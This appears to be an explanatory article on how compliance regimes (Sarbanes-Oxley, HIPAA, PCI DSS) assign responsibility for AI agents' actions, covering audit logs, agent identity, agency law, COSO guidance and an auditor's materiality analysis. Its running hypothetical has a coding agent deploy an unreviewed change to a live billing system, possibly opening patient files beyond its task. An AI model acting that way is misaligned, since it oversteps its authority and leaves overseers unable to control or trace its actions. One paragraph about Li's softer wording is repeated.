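# How Compliance Regimes Assign Responsibility for What AI Agents Do

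## The rules, the agents and the question of who acted

A compliance regime is a set of binding rules together with the people who check that a firm follows them. The rules may come from a statute, a regulation or a private contract. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out steps in other systems to reach a goal. Companies now let AI agents change software, post accounting entries and read patient and card records, mostly under rules written when only employees and conventional programs did such work. Those rules depend on attribution, which means that a reviewer must be able to trace an action to its actor (the person, program or account recorded as taking it) and then to an accountable person (the human or company that must answer for it). AI agents make it harder to identify both the actor and the accountable person.

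Three regimes matter most to a US company that puts agents to this kind of work.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron, to protect investors from false accounts. The Securities and Exchange Commission enforces it. Each year the management of a listed company assesses its internal control over financial reporting, which is the set of procedures that give reasonable assurance that the published accounts are right. At larger companies, an outside auditor gives a separate opinion under standards set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). A company must tell investors if its controls fail, and an executive who wilfully certifies a false report can be fined up to $5 million and imprisoned for up to 20 years.

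HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, protects patients' health information. Regulations from the Department of Health and Human Services set the detailed rules, which bind hospitals, insurers and the "business associates" that handle patient data for them. HIPAA does not require an annual outside audit. The department's Office for Civil Rights investigates complaints and reported breaches and can impose civil penalties that rise with the degree of fault. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges for knowing misuse.

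PCI DSS, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, protects card data and is enforced through contracts. A council founded by the card networks publishes the standard. The networks impose it on banks, and the banks pass it on to the merchants whose card payments they process. Outside assessors check large merchants, while many smaller ones fill in a self-assessment. A merchant that fails to comply can be fined through its bank and can eventually lose the ability to take cards.

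### One billing change under three regimes

Suppose a listed company bills patients on behalf of hospitals and accepts card payments. An engineer there starts a coding agent and asks it to fix how the billing program handles part-payments. The coding agent rewrites the program, a reviewing agent approves the change, and the coding agent deploys it to the live system without any human having read the new code. From then on, the program posts some payments to different ledger accounts and reads patient and card records to do so.

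Sarbanes-Oxley applies to the ledger postings, HIPAA to the patient records and PCI DSS to the card records. Suppose three months later an auditor finds revenue in the wrong account and asks who changed the program. How much the auditor can find out depends a good deal on how the coding agent logged in.

### Three ways in, and the log each leaves

The easiest arrangement is delegated access, in which the agent works with the engineer's own login. AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*, the documentation for the activity log of Amazon's cloud, has a sample entry for a user named Alice. Its core is two fields:

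```
"type": "IAMUser"
"userName": "Alice"
```

With the engineer's name in place of Alice's, the entry would be the same whether she typed the command or the agent issued it. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, says logs commonly fail to distinguish an agent's call from the user's own. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), who work for a company that builds agent controls, go further in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, claiming that the two look identical in every downstream log. "Every" is too strong, because AWS runs a server for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, and records calls through it as a separate event type, with a session number and a copy of the request. Such an event shows a reviewer that the call came through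 a channel built for AI models, but an agent that runs ordinary commands with the engineer's keys doesn't produce one.

A company may instead give the agent a service account, a login that belongs to a program and not to a person. Several programs often share one. The nearest thing in Amazon's log is an entry for a role, a bundle of permissions that different people or programs can take on for a session:

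```
"type": "AssumedRole"
"arn": ".../RoleToBeAssumed/MySessionName"
```

The reviewer now knows which permissions applied and in which session. If six programs and two engineers can take on the role, the reviewer may not be able to tell from the entry which of them did. AWS has a `sourceIdentity` field that carries the original user's name through the session, but an administrator has to set it up beforehand.

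Firms have tolerated vague service accounts for decades, partly because a conventional program does the same thing every time it runs. A reviewer who knows that the payroll job ran can read its code to see what it did, but can't work out an agent's actions this way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual faults of service accounts (long-lived credentials, standing permissions, no review) and adds two that come with agents: an agent chooses its actions at runtime from inputs the developer never saw, and it can pass work to other agents.

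The third arrangement gives the agent an identity of its own. GitHub's *Agentic audit log events*, from the code-hosting company, shows these fields for an agent that proposes a code change:

```
action: pull_request.create
actor_is_agent: true
agent_session_id: 012345a6-7890...
user: octocat
```

Here the reviewer can see that an agent acted, in which session, and which person started it ("octocat" is GitHub's sample user). The code history can hold the same information. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), each change by its Copilot coding agent since March 2026 lists Copilot as author and the human who gave the task as co-author, with a link to the full session log. That link would be more useful to the billing company's auditor than any of the names, because the log may show why the agent moved the postings.

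One system can also pass the names of both the engineer and the agent to the next. The engineer logs in, and the agent separately proves its identity. An authorization server then issues a short-lived token that names the engineer as the person represented and, in a field called `act`, the agent as the party acting. The billing system checks the token before allowing the call and can write both names to its log. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes that the token also state the task, the permitted tools, a budget and an expiry time.

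Large vendors have begun to sell identity services for agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud both offer them, and that Google binds each identity to a trusted runtime environment so that an agent cannot reuse stolen credentials. But an agent with its own identity can still be hard to identify in a log. Microsoft has added an `agentType` field to the audit log of Entra, its login service, to mark which entries are agents. On another page, however, Microsoft warns that audit logs do not distinguish agents by default, and that the activity log for its Graph interface lists an agent with a user account as a user. A reviewer has to match that entry against the sign-in log to find out whether the user was an agent.

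Official guidance is at an early stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public in February how to bind an agent's actions to a human's authorization. The draft drew more than 600 responses. NIST's demonstration project was still being planned in November, according to the conference listing for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

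### Who acted, who had authority, who answers

Even a perfect log would settle only one of the three things the billing company's auditor needs to know.

| Question | Where the answer comes from | In the billing example |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | The log | The coding agent wrote and deployed the change; the reviewing agent approved it |
| Who had authority? | Access rules, and what the engineer asked for | The coding agent's login could deploy; whether anyone meant it to is unclear |
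| Who answers? | Law, contracts and the company's own appointments | Towards outsiders, the company; inside it, perhaps nobody in particular |

People easily confuse one row with another, and treat the name on a login as proof of who is to blame. A manager who sees the engineer's name in the log may conclude that she made the change and must answer for it, when she may never have seen it. If the log shows the agent's name instead, the manager may conclude that no human is responsible.

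Authority is harder to establish for AI agents than it was for older software. When a user clicks "approve payment", the click clearly records what the user allowed. An AI agent, as South points out, has to work out the extent of its authority from loose instructions, which may arrive as a forwarded email thread or a voice message. The engineer asked for a fix to part-payments but may not have meant the agent to put it live. The access system can confirm only that the login had permission to deploy, and a broad login permits many things that nobody had in mind. Oswal and Cadeddu distinguish identity from authority, calling a proven identity with no policy attached "a label". They argue that even a perfectly aligned agent needs limits, because authority belongs to the deployment and not to the model. That seems right, since a well-behaved coding agent with too broad a login is still a control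 problem.

### Why auditors want two people, a procedure and a record

Under *AS 2201*, the PCAOB's standard for auditing financial controls, the auditor looks for any material weakness, which is a control deficiency or combination of deficiencies that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement going uncaught. Such a weakness can exist even when the accounts contain no material error. So the billing company could not clear itself just by showing that the coding agent's work was correct. It would also have to show that its procedures would probably have caught a mistake.

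Separation of duties is the oldest such procedure. It divides a task so that no single actor can both make a change and approve it, so a theft requires an accomplice and a mistake has to get past a second reviewer. AS 2201 tells auditors that controls usually run a higher risk of missing fraud than of missing error, and directs them to the procedures for initiating, authorizing, recording and processing journal entries. In the billing example, the log lists two actors, a coding agent and a reviewing agent. But if both run on the same model and were configured by the same engineer, the reviewing agent may share every blind spot of the coding agent, and the log cannot rule that out.

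Change control is the required procedure of requesting, testing, approving and recording a change before making it to a live system. Auditors care about it because they cannot recalculate every bill. Instead, they test that the program computes bills correctly and then rely on it for the rest of the year. That is justified only if every later change to the program followed the procedure.

The audit trail is the stored record from which a reviewer can reconstruct who did what, and when. Oswal and Cadeddu observe that in most firms the party whose conduct is in question also writes, stores and displays the log, which is good enough for debugging but not for resolving a dispute. Their own system signs each entry and chains it to the ones before it, so that an outsider can check an exported copy. They concede that an operator with access to both the database and the signing keys could still rewrite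 the history, and that only someone who held an earlier copy could prove it. The Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic commerce is coming* (2026) raises a separate concern that regulators have not updated audit-trail standards for logs that AI systems generate. The think tank otherwise sees most of the risks of agents that buy and pay as familiar.

### Software as an instrument in law

If the auditor's question turns into a lawsuit, the word "agent" becomes misleading. In US common law, an agent is a person who consents to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. The standard summary of this law, the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), counts individuals and corporations as persons, but not computer programs (section 1.04). DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* explains that the law therefore treats a program as an instrument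 of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine.

This leaves a company with fewer defenses for its software than for its staff. An employer can sometimes escape liability when an employee goes on a "frolic", the courts' term for conduct outside the job. DeMott rejects the analogy for software. Agency law treats a program's malfunction, even one its user did not foresee, like that of any other tool. A program also owes the company none of the duties that a legal agent owes its principal. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds that computer science has given little thought to loyalty or to the outsiders who deal with an agent, both of which are central to agency law.

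Statutes on electronic commerce reach the same result by another route. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law that 49 of the 50 states have adopted, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts without review by an individual. The official comment calls such a program a tool of the person who employs it, and explains that the attribution rule ensures a record is attributed to the person operating or programming the machine, not to the machine. Under section 14 of the Massachusetts version, the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, two such programs can form a contract that no human has read. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also accepts contracts made by electronic agents,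 if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". TinyFish's *The load bearing word*, a commentary from an AI company, objects that E-SIGN does not define what makes an action attributable.

The tool theory is harder to apply to a program that decides for itself what to do, as the drafters foresaw in 1999. They reasoned in their comment that a tool has "no independent volition of its own", but allowed that artificial intelligence might one day produce programs that act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to interpret the definition accordingly. Kolt (2026) finds agency law useful for describing the problem because it deals with discretion, loyalty and unequal information, but doubts that its usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that make opaque decisions at great speed. California has addressed autonomy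 by statute. Under California Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since January 1, 2026 according to the law firm Baker Botts, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not plead that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Other defences remain open, including arguments about causation and foreseeability.

"The agent did it" is therefore a poor answer for the billing company to give an outsider. But the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act doesn't settle who inside the company is responsible, because it covers dealings between parties, and its "person" can be a corporation. A court could hold the company to its agent's acts without deciding whether the engineer, her manager or whoever set up the reviewing agent should have stopped the change. The PCI Security Standards Council's guidance on AI, however, puts ultimate responsibility for an AI system's actions on a single human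 individual.

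## Sarbanes-Oxley: who performs a control over the accounts

Sarbanes-Oxley also makes individual people responsible, based on the office they hold. Under section 302, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company sign a certificate with every quarterly and annual report. They certify that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood and fairly presents the company's condition. They also certify that they are responsible for the company's controls. Section 906 requires a second certificate, which carries the criminal penalties.

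Section 404 requires yearly checks on controls. Management makes an assessment under 404(a), and at larger companies the outside auditor gives a separate opinion under 404(b). Companies have long complained about the cost of 404(b). Cunningham (2025), testifying to a House subcommittee, called for Congress to reassess it, arguing that the Act too often puts "process over performance".

These duties apply whatever tool keeps the books. The PCAOB defines internal control over financial reporting as a process designed by the company's principal executive and financial officers, or under their supervision. When the billing company's coding agent changes how revenue reaches the ledger, it changes a process the chief financial officer is supposed to supervise, even if she doesn't know the agent exists. She cannot delegate her certification to the engineer or the agent's vendor.

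She can collect signatures from the people below her. EY's *Optimizing your sub-certification process for resilience and disruption* (2026) describes these "sub-certifications" as central to how companies now comply with the Act. At the billing company, the head of billing systems might sign an internal statement about changes to the billing program. The officers remain responsible, but they have someone to ask about each part of the accounts. Somebody has to sign for the agent too, and that person must know that it exists. KPMG (2026) found in July that many finance departments can manage the AI they know about but have no reliable way to account for everything in use, including workflows that employees build themselves. Some finance leaders have started central catalogs of their agents, but they often find it harder to staff the team that should review the catalog than to build it.

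### A person or a fixed program

A control is any step that prevents or catches errors in the accounts, such as a manager's approval of a program change or a software check that blocks entries that don't balance. The auditor picks the controls that matter most and tests them under the PCAOB's AS 2201. That standard's wording suits controls performed by a person, like the approval, or by a fixed program, like the software check.

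Several paragraphs are clearly written for controls performed by people. Under paragraph .42, the auditor considers whether a control would work if operated by "persons possessing the necessary authority and competence". Under .44, the auditor tests whether "the person performing the control" has both. Under .A3, a control is deficient if it does not allow "management or employees" to prevent or detect misstatements in time during their normal work. A note to .A5 lists the limits of any control system: lapses in judgment, human failures, collusion, and managers who override the rules.

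For programs, the standard allows auditors to use benchmarking. They test an automated control once to set a baseline. In later years, they may rely on that result instead of repeating the test if they confirm that the control has not changed and that the company's controls over program changes, access and computer operations still work. Under paragraph .B31, benchmarking is more suitable when the control matches a defined program, the program rarely changes, and reliable records show when the company compiled the version in use.

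We can first treat the reviewing agent that approved the billing change as a person. Its login lets it approve changes, but authority under .44 also requires that someone at the company gave it the job. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), a paper by practitioners on agents in regulated finance, describes access reviews that found service accounts with permissions no role could justify, because the access model was designed for employees with defined duties. These permissions led to adverse audit findings whether or not anyone had attacked the system.

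Competence is harder to assess. An auditor can look at an employee's training and experience. In a walkthrough, which follows one transaction from its origin to the financial records, the auditor also asks staff what they understand the procedure to require. An agent will answer such questions fluently, but its answer is newly generated text and may not describe how it reached its approval. The auditor could give it test cases instead, which might measure competence better than a résumé does, but the result holds only until the vendor updates the model. Paragraph .47 lists a change in the key personnel who perform a control as something that affects risk. A model update is a fair equivalent, because it changes what performs the control even though the login stays the same.

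Treating the agent as a fixed program doesn't work much better. PwC's *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* points out that periodic testing depends on stable behavior, and agents can behave differently between runs when their inputs or context change.

Suppose an agent wrongly approves one item in a hundred, at random. An auditor who tests 25 items has a 78% chance (0.99 to the power of 25) of seeing no errors, and would need to test about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Real errors are also unlikely to be random. The agent may handle every ordinary payment correctly but fail on every one with an unusual note attached, and even a large sample could miss the problem if it included no such payments.

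A company can narrow the gap by freezing the model version, the instructions and the settings, so that the same input gives nearly the same output. It can then argue that the agent is an unchanged program. That may be a good argument for an agent with a narrow job and tidy inputs. It is weaker for the reviewing agent, whose input is whatever code and comments the coding agent writes. According to paragraph .B30, an automated control may depend on related files and data, as when an interest calculation draws on a table of rates. Nearly everything a reviewing agent does depends on its input in this way.

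None of this makes it unlawful to use an AI agent as a control. AS 2201 accepts automated controls, and paragraph .47 treats them as generally lower risk than controls that rely on an individual, if the surrounding computer controls work. But the auditor loses an easy way to get assurance, and must either test the agent heavily every year or test a human control that the company puts above it. The billing program, by contrast, is ordinary code once deployed, so an auditor could benchmark it. However, the coding agent may rewrite it any week, and every relevant rewrite invalidates the baseline.

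### COSO's rules for generative AI

Companies that want a more detailed answer will probably turn to the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a joint body of five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. SEC rules require management to assess its controls against a recognized framework, and COSO's 2013 framework is the usual choice. The auditor must use the same framework. On February 23, 2026, COSO released guidance on applying its framework to generative AI, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026). The guidance isn't binding, but an auditor will probably want to know why a company departs far from it.

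COSO had earlier published guidance on software robots, which carry out predefined tasks by imitating a person's actions on a screen. These robots follow fixed rules, so they fit the fixed-program category. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) contrasts them with generative AI, a term it extends to agents. Because generative AI's outputs are probabilistic and can be wrong even when they are worded confidently, COSO wants companies to treat them as claims that need validation.

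COSO advises companies to give each AI tool a named owner who can change it and must answer for its results. This would give the billing company an accountable person inside the firm, which electronic-commerce law does not provide. The owner would have real work to do, because COSO treats an agent's instructions, thresholds and data connections as controlled settings, much like program code. Changing them requires an approval, a version record and a way to undo the change.

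COSO also asks companies to separate the power to configure an AI system from the authority to approve or review its outputs. If one engineer set up both the coding agent and the reviewing agent, the billing company has not done this. For AI-related changes, however, COSO accepts an independent validation step that is "human or automated", so a reviewing agent might qualify if another team had configured it and it ran on a different model.

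For auditors, the most useful part of COSO's guidance is its test of when management relies on AI. Management does so when it uses an AI system's output as part of the evidence that a financial control is well designed or works. COSO gives the example of a tool that matches journal entries to supporting documents. Managers are relying on the tool if they approve the postings from its output alone, but not if the person in charge of the control redoes the matching, on all of the items or a sample, and documents the review.

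If management relies on the tool, the company must meet the usual evidence standards for financial controls. It must document the prompt, the configuration and the model version, explain how it chose its samples and resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to show how the control worked. COSO expects proportionately less documentation and evidence when management does not rely on the tool.

The test sensibly depends on what the managers did, not on how advanced the tool is. But COSO sets no minimum for the sample. A manager who redoes 10 matches a month out of 10,000 could claim not to rely on the tool, and keep thinner records, while relying on it for the other 9,990. An auditor applying the test seriously would have to ask whether the sample could have revealed a material error.

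COSO's auto-posting example shows how a company might let an agent act alone. A reconciliation agent posts an entry by itself only if its confidence in the match exceeds a validated threshold and no policy exception applies. It sends everything else to a queue, with enough context for a human to decide. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and the company must log the evidence, sample the results afterwards and monitor the model's behavior for changes.

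This arrangement separates duties by having several people approve the rule under which the agent posts, instead of having a second person approve each posting. That seems a reasonable way to handle volumes no human could check, and it could be used outside accounting. Its weak point is the confidence score, because a threshold that worked on last year's invoices may be unreliable when a supplier changes its invoice format.

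Another COSO case, "The Vanishing Accrual", involves a change of that kind. An accounting team let a generative AI process record expected expenses from past invoice patterns. One supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the model did not detect the change, and the process failed to record the month's expense. The team found the gap at month end by analyzing variances in the figures, an ordinary accounting check that did not depend on the model detecting the new billing pattern. It closed the books late and made an adjustment the following month. The team then added alerts for changed patterns, a controller's review of the logic at each close, and limits beyond which a human must investigate. COSO names no company, so the case does not show how often such errors happen.

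### Agents that share a model, a login or a vendor

A company may have an owner for every agent and still have problems when the agents work together. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) warns that a chain of agents can combine previously separate roles into a single process. The risk is greater if the agents share a model.

The collusion that AS 2201 warns of normally requires two people to agree, but two agents running on the same model can miss the same error independently. KPMG adds that an agent may build on another's flawed output because checking that output is not part of its task. The firm presents these as risks and gives no measurements. Using two different models would help only to the extent that their errors differ, and experiments have begun to measure how much they do.

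KPMG also warns that shared service accounts weaken the audit trail. If the coding agent and the reviewing agent use the same login, the company may be unable to prove that different actors made and approved the change, even when they did. Under AS 2201, the absence of detected errors does not prove that a control is effective, so the auditor cannot assume the control worked because the financial accounts look right.

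Many companies will switch on an agent inside accounting software they already rent rather than build one. The company's auditor usually relies on a SOC 1 report, in which an auditor hired by the software vendor describes and tests the vendor's controls that are relevant to customers' accounts. The company's auditor must consider which controls the report covered, what the tests found, and how long before the company's year-end the testing stopped.

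KPMG doubts that standard SOC 1 reports cover the risks that agents bring. A report might show that only authorized vendor staff can alter the software, but contain nothing on how the vendor tests a new model before it starts classifying customers' invoices. A report covering January to September also would not cover a new model that the vendor installs in November. AS 2201 requires the customer's auditor to ask management about changes after the period covered, but management can report only the changes it has identified. KPMG expects customers to rely more on controls that their own staff perform. It also cautions against treating a vendor's AI certification as a substitute, since such certifications generally do not address the specific points where a process could introduce errors into the accounts.

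SEC staff have the same concern. Ho (2026), in *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting*, reports that Michal Dusza, a deputy chief accountant at the agency, asked at a conference in June whether management had "the right handle" on AI in its providers' systems. Dusza also worried about AI spreading from within companies. A small group of suitable people used to control changes to financial systems, but companies now encourage employees at every level to build things with AI.

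### Can officers sign for an agent nobody can explain?

Even if the billing company follows all this advice, nobody may be able to explain why the reviewing agent approved a given change. Alex Li argues that this weakens the executives' certification. Li says sections 302 and 404 assume that humans design, operate and monitor controls, that someone can identify who operated each one, and that an auditor can reconstruct the evidence. Li identifies six structural gaps where AI agents do not fit the Act's assumptions. Li calls the central problem "epistemic opacity in the certification chain", meaning that the chief executive certifies controls whose decision logic nobody can inspect or repeat.

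In one version of the claim, Li writes that the certifier "cannot meaningfully evaluate" such processes, and in the other only that the assurance "may be attenuated" when material reporting depends on them. The weaker version is easier to defend because much depends on what the agent does and how easily someone can check it.

In the other, Li says only that the assurance "may be attenuated" when material reporting depends on them. The softer wording is easier to defend because much depends on what the agent does and how easily someone can check it.

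Sampath (2026) argues that when a model produces a figure, the officer's "reasonable basis" for signing weakens, and the officer cannot trace the number back to anyone who can account for it. An article in Compliance Week similarly argues that escalation works only if there is a particular person or role to question.

COSO replies that its framework "remains a durable foundation", provided companies allow for the unusual features of generative AI. The table compares the main assumptions Li identifies with COSO's guidance.

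| Assumption behind sections 302 and 404 | COSO's answer | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Humans design, operate and monitor controls | A named owner, and human checks in proportion to the risk | Automated checks are allowed too, so a human may see few of the agent's actions |
| Someone can identify who operated a control | Assigned roles and detailed logs | A shared login still hides which agent acted |
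| A control behaves the same way each time | Validation, retesting and set tolerances for error | COSO gives no error rate at which a control has failed |
| An auditor can reconstruct the evidence | Stored prompts, outputs, settings and model versions | The records show what went in and came out, and may not show why |

COSO has the stronger case on most of these points. Officers have never known the reasons behind every entry in the ledger. A finance chief with 400 clerks depends on controls over their work, and a clerk, like an agent, cannot reproduce her thinking on demand. The law requires reasonable assurance, and under AS 2201 a control may be effective despite an occasional deviation. If someone can check an agent's result against an independent record, such as a bank statement, an officer can reasonably sign without knowing how the agent reached it.

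Li's argument is much stronger when the figure is a judgment. The billing company may have to estimate how much of its unpaid bills it will collect. No outside record can confirm that estimate for months, so the reasoning behind it is a large part of the evidence. A human who made the estimate could at least explain and defend it under questioning. EY observes that many organizations can control the final output but cannot consistently show how they reached a decision, including the inputs, the model's output and the human review. For estimates, that gap may leave the auditor with too little to test.

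Officers certify the report to their knowledge, so an officer who knew nothing about a flawed agent has not necessarily lied. If AI governance copied this personal signature, opacity could protect the person the signature is supposed to expose. The signature has force under Sarbanes-Oxley because officers must also evaluate and report on the controls, which obliges them to find out about flaws. It would be much weaker without that duty and an auditor to test it.

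### Where the regulators stand

Neither the SEC nor the PCAOB has settled the matter with a rule. Ho reports that Dusza thought it would be hard to write anything prescriptive while the technology changes so fast. For now, he pointed companies to principles-based frameworks such as COSO's and to the SEC's existing guidance for management. He said staff would probably issue reminders in the following months, mostly as questions for companies to ask themselves.

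The PCAOB has studied the subject for longer. It set up a working group of outside technology specialists in November 2022 and posted the group's findings nearly three years later in *A Study by and Recommendations From the Technology Innovation Alliance Working Group* (2025). In May 2026 it announced a research project on what it might need to do about the growing use of technology-based tools by auditors and by the companies that prepare accounts, according to Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Update on Standard-Setting Priorities* (2026). The project was part of an interim agenda, in place while the board analyzed public comments (PCAOB, 2026). The board consulted again on standard setting in June and updated its agendas around the start of October, according to Bramwell's *PCAOB Updates Agendas for Standard Setting, Research, Rulemaking* (2026).

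As of late November, the research project is still open. PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* lists it as "Data and Technology", with a scope that may change and no completion date. The current standard-setting projects cover comfort letters to underwriters, auditor independence, fraud, illegal acts by clients, and companies that may not survive, and none is a revision of AS 2201. Amendments to AS 2201 take effect on December 15, 2026. They change paragraph .09 and add paragraph .99, but do not change the wording about persons and automated controls.

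Guidance may come sooner than a new standard. PCAOB staff plan to advise auditors on "super intelligence", both where companies use it in financial reporting and where auditors use it themselves. Their agenda does not define the term, which presumably includes AI systems far less capable than what researchers mean by it. Such guidance could explain how to apply paragraph .44 to an agent, but it could not change the paragraph's text. KPMG says that external auditors already ask companies directly whether AI is involved in their financial reporting.

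### A $6 million error against $5 million materiality

The billing example, with invented figures, shows how an auditor would apply the existing rules today. The company's financial year ends on December 31, and the coding agent's change went live in early October. The rewritten program uses different ledger accounts and also dates some part-payments too early. In January the auditor finds that $6 million of revenue recorded in December belongs in the new year. The auditor has set materiality at $5 million, meaning that an error above that amount could plausibly influence an investor.

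The accounts are therefore materially wrong until the company corrects them. That alone does not prove a material weakness, because the test is whether the company can prevent such an error or catch it in time. Under the PCAOB's standard, the auditor first looks for a deficiency, which here is in change control. No human read the code, and the reviewing agent may have been prone to the same mistakes as the coding agent. The auditor could call this a flaw in the control's design, or a failure in operation because the performer lacked authority or competence, but the choice makes little difference to the rest of the analysis.

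The auditor next assesses severity, which depends on likelihood and size. The likelihood test is met if there is a reasonable possibility that the controls would miss a misstatement, and the auditor need not put a percentage on it. To judge size, the auditor considers how large the misstatement could have been, not just the $6 million that occurred. Suppose the program handles $40 million of part-payments a quarter. Much of that was exposed to the same flaw, so the potential error is well above $5 million.

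The auditor then looks for a compensating control, another check precise enough to catch a material error. Suppose the company's controller compares each month's revenue with the hospitals' treatment records and investigates any difference above a fixed limit. The auditor's conclusion depends heavily on the size of that limit and on whether the controller did the review.

| What the auditor finds | Probable conclusion |
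|---|---|
| The limit is $1 million, and the controller caught and corrected the $6 million before the auditor raised it | A deficiency in change control, but probably not a material weakness |
| The limit is $8 million, and only the auditor caught the error | A material weakness |
| The limit is $1 million, but nobody did the December comparison | A material weakness, since the check existed only on paper |
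| The limit is $8 million, and the actual error was only $2 million | Probably still a material weakness, since the same flaw could have misdated far more |

In the case where only the auditor caught the $6 million, the standard lists that kind of discovery as an indicator of a material weakness. The $2 million case is the most instructive for AI agents, because the company cannot defend a badly supervised agent by pointing out that it has done little harm so far. Few rules written for AI are as strict about harm that has not happened yet, and this part of the regime would transfer well. But it needs a threshold like materiality, which is easier to set for revenue than for most of the damage an agent could do.

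If the auditor finds a material weakness at year-end, the opinion on the company's controls must be adverse. The company can still correct the $6 million and receive a clean opinion on the accounts. It could also have avoided the adverse opinion if it had discovered the flaw in October and put a qualified human approver in place. The auditor could then have judged the new control instead, provided it ran long enough before December 31 to be tested.

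The auditor can reach all these conclusions without deciding whether the engineer or the coding agent caused the error. Attribution matters for a narrower purpose, to show whether someone with the proper authority approved the change. The officers are responsible for the controls in either case, but under these sections only for controls that bear on the financial statements. Courts have also limited the related phrase "internal accounting controls." If the same agent had read 10,000 patient files it had no reason to open, and posted nothing to the ledger, the auditor might have had no finding to report.

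## HIPAA: access for "persons or software programs"

Under HIPAA, those 10,000 patient files would be the main problem, even if every ledger entry were correct. Two sets of HIPAA regulations apply to the files. The Privacy Rule limits what a company may do with health information that identifies a patient. The Security Rule requires safeguards for such information in electronic form, including logins, logs and a responsible official. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published the Security Rule in 2003 and last revised it in 2013, well before language models had logins.

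### Is an agent a "user"?

In its first technical requirement, section 164.312(a)(1), the Security Rule requires a company to allow access only to "persons or software programs" that it has granted access rights (*Technical safeguards*, in eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations). The coding agent is a software program, so the company may let it into patient records once it has granted the agent those rights.

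The requirements that follow do not mention software programs. The company must assign "a unique name and/or number for identifying and tracking user identity", and must verify that a "person or entity" seeking access is the one claimed. FindLaw's *Definitions* defines a user as "a person or entity with authorized access". eCFR's *General Administrative Requirements* defines a person as a human being, a trust or estate, a partnership, a corporation, or an "other entity, public or private".

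An AI agent is hard to call a person, because it is not a human and has little in common with trusts and corporations. The word "entity" might cover it. The definition of a person already includes entities, so if "or entity" adds anything, it might add machines. But lawyers often write in such pairs without intending the second word to add anything, and the definition of authentication in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) mentions only a person, "the corroboration that a person is the one claimed". On the likelier reading, an agent isn't a user, and the company has no express duty to give it its own name.

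The definition of workforce is clearer. It covers employees, volunteers, trainees and "other persons" whose work the company directly controls, paid or unpaid. An agent is under the company's direct control, but it would have to be a person to qualify.

| Requirement | Key words | Does it cover an AI agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | "persons or software programs" | Yes |
| Unique identification | "user identity" | Probably not |
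| Authentication | "person or entity" | Probably not |
| Audit controls | "activity in information systems" | Yes, whatever caused the activity |
| Sanctions | members of the workforce | No |

The gap matters most with delegated access, when the agent works under the engineer's login. The company granted access to her and perhaps never considered the agent. The coding agent chooses which records to open, while a web browser opens the record its user clicks on. This difference weakens an argument the company's lawyers could make, that the agent is like a browser, which also opens patient records under its user's login without being granted rights of its own. The company is supposed to authorize access according to the recipient's role, and an agent sent to fix part-payments has a much narrower role than an engineer who supports the whole billing system.

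The Security Rule has no test for when a tool becomes a program that needs its own grant of access rights. A careful company would give a separate grant to any software that selects records on its own.

### Who answers for what the agent opens

HIPAA's civil penalties apply to "covered entities", such as hospitals and insurers, and to their business associates. The definition of a business associate explicitly includes billing, so the billing company is one.

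The billing company's AI vendor may also be a business associate, because the term includes a subcontractor that receives or stores patient data on behalf of a business associate. If the coding agent sends patient records to a model on the vendor's servers, the vendor is a business associate, and the two companies need a contract that restricts what the vendor does with the data. If the model runs on the billing company's own machines and the vendor never receives any records, the vendor probably isn't a business associate. The agent cannot be one, because this definition also requires a person.

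These chains can get long, because a vendor may rent its model from one firm and its storage from another. Each company has to accept the same restrictions on patient data. In TechTarget's *Key HIPAA compliance considerations for agentic AI tools*, the health lawyer Jordan Cohen says that one of the main difficulties is keeping track of "the sheer number of different business associates" that may be involved in an AI system.

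Under section 160.402(a), HHS penalizes a company that has violated the rules. Paragraph (c) also makes the company liable for violations by its legal agents. Under the "Federal common law of agency", a business associate is liable for what its workforce and subcontractors do within the scope of the agency. A hospital is liable for its billing company in the same way if the billing company is its legal agent. That depends mostly on whether the hospital has the right to control how the billing company does the work, as HHS explained in *Modifications to the HIPAA Privacy, Security, Enforcement, and Breach Notification Rules* (2013), which introduced the present wording.

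Paragraph (c) does not cover an AI agent's acts, because the law treats a program as an instrument, not a legal agent. HHS can still hold the company liable, because the duties to limit access and to record activity are the company's own. If its software opens files that it should not, the company has failed in those duties, much as if it had left a database open to the internet.

The company may even be worse off with an AI agent than with an employee. When a clerk looks up a former spouse's records out of spite, the company can argue that the clerk was acting outside the scope of the job, but it has no such argument for a program. Section 160.402 does not mention software, so this is an inference from its structure, but any other result would be hard to reconcile with the text.

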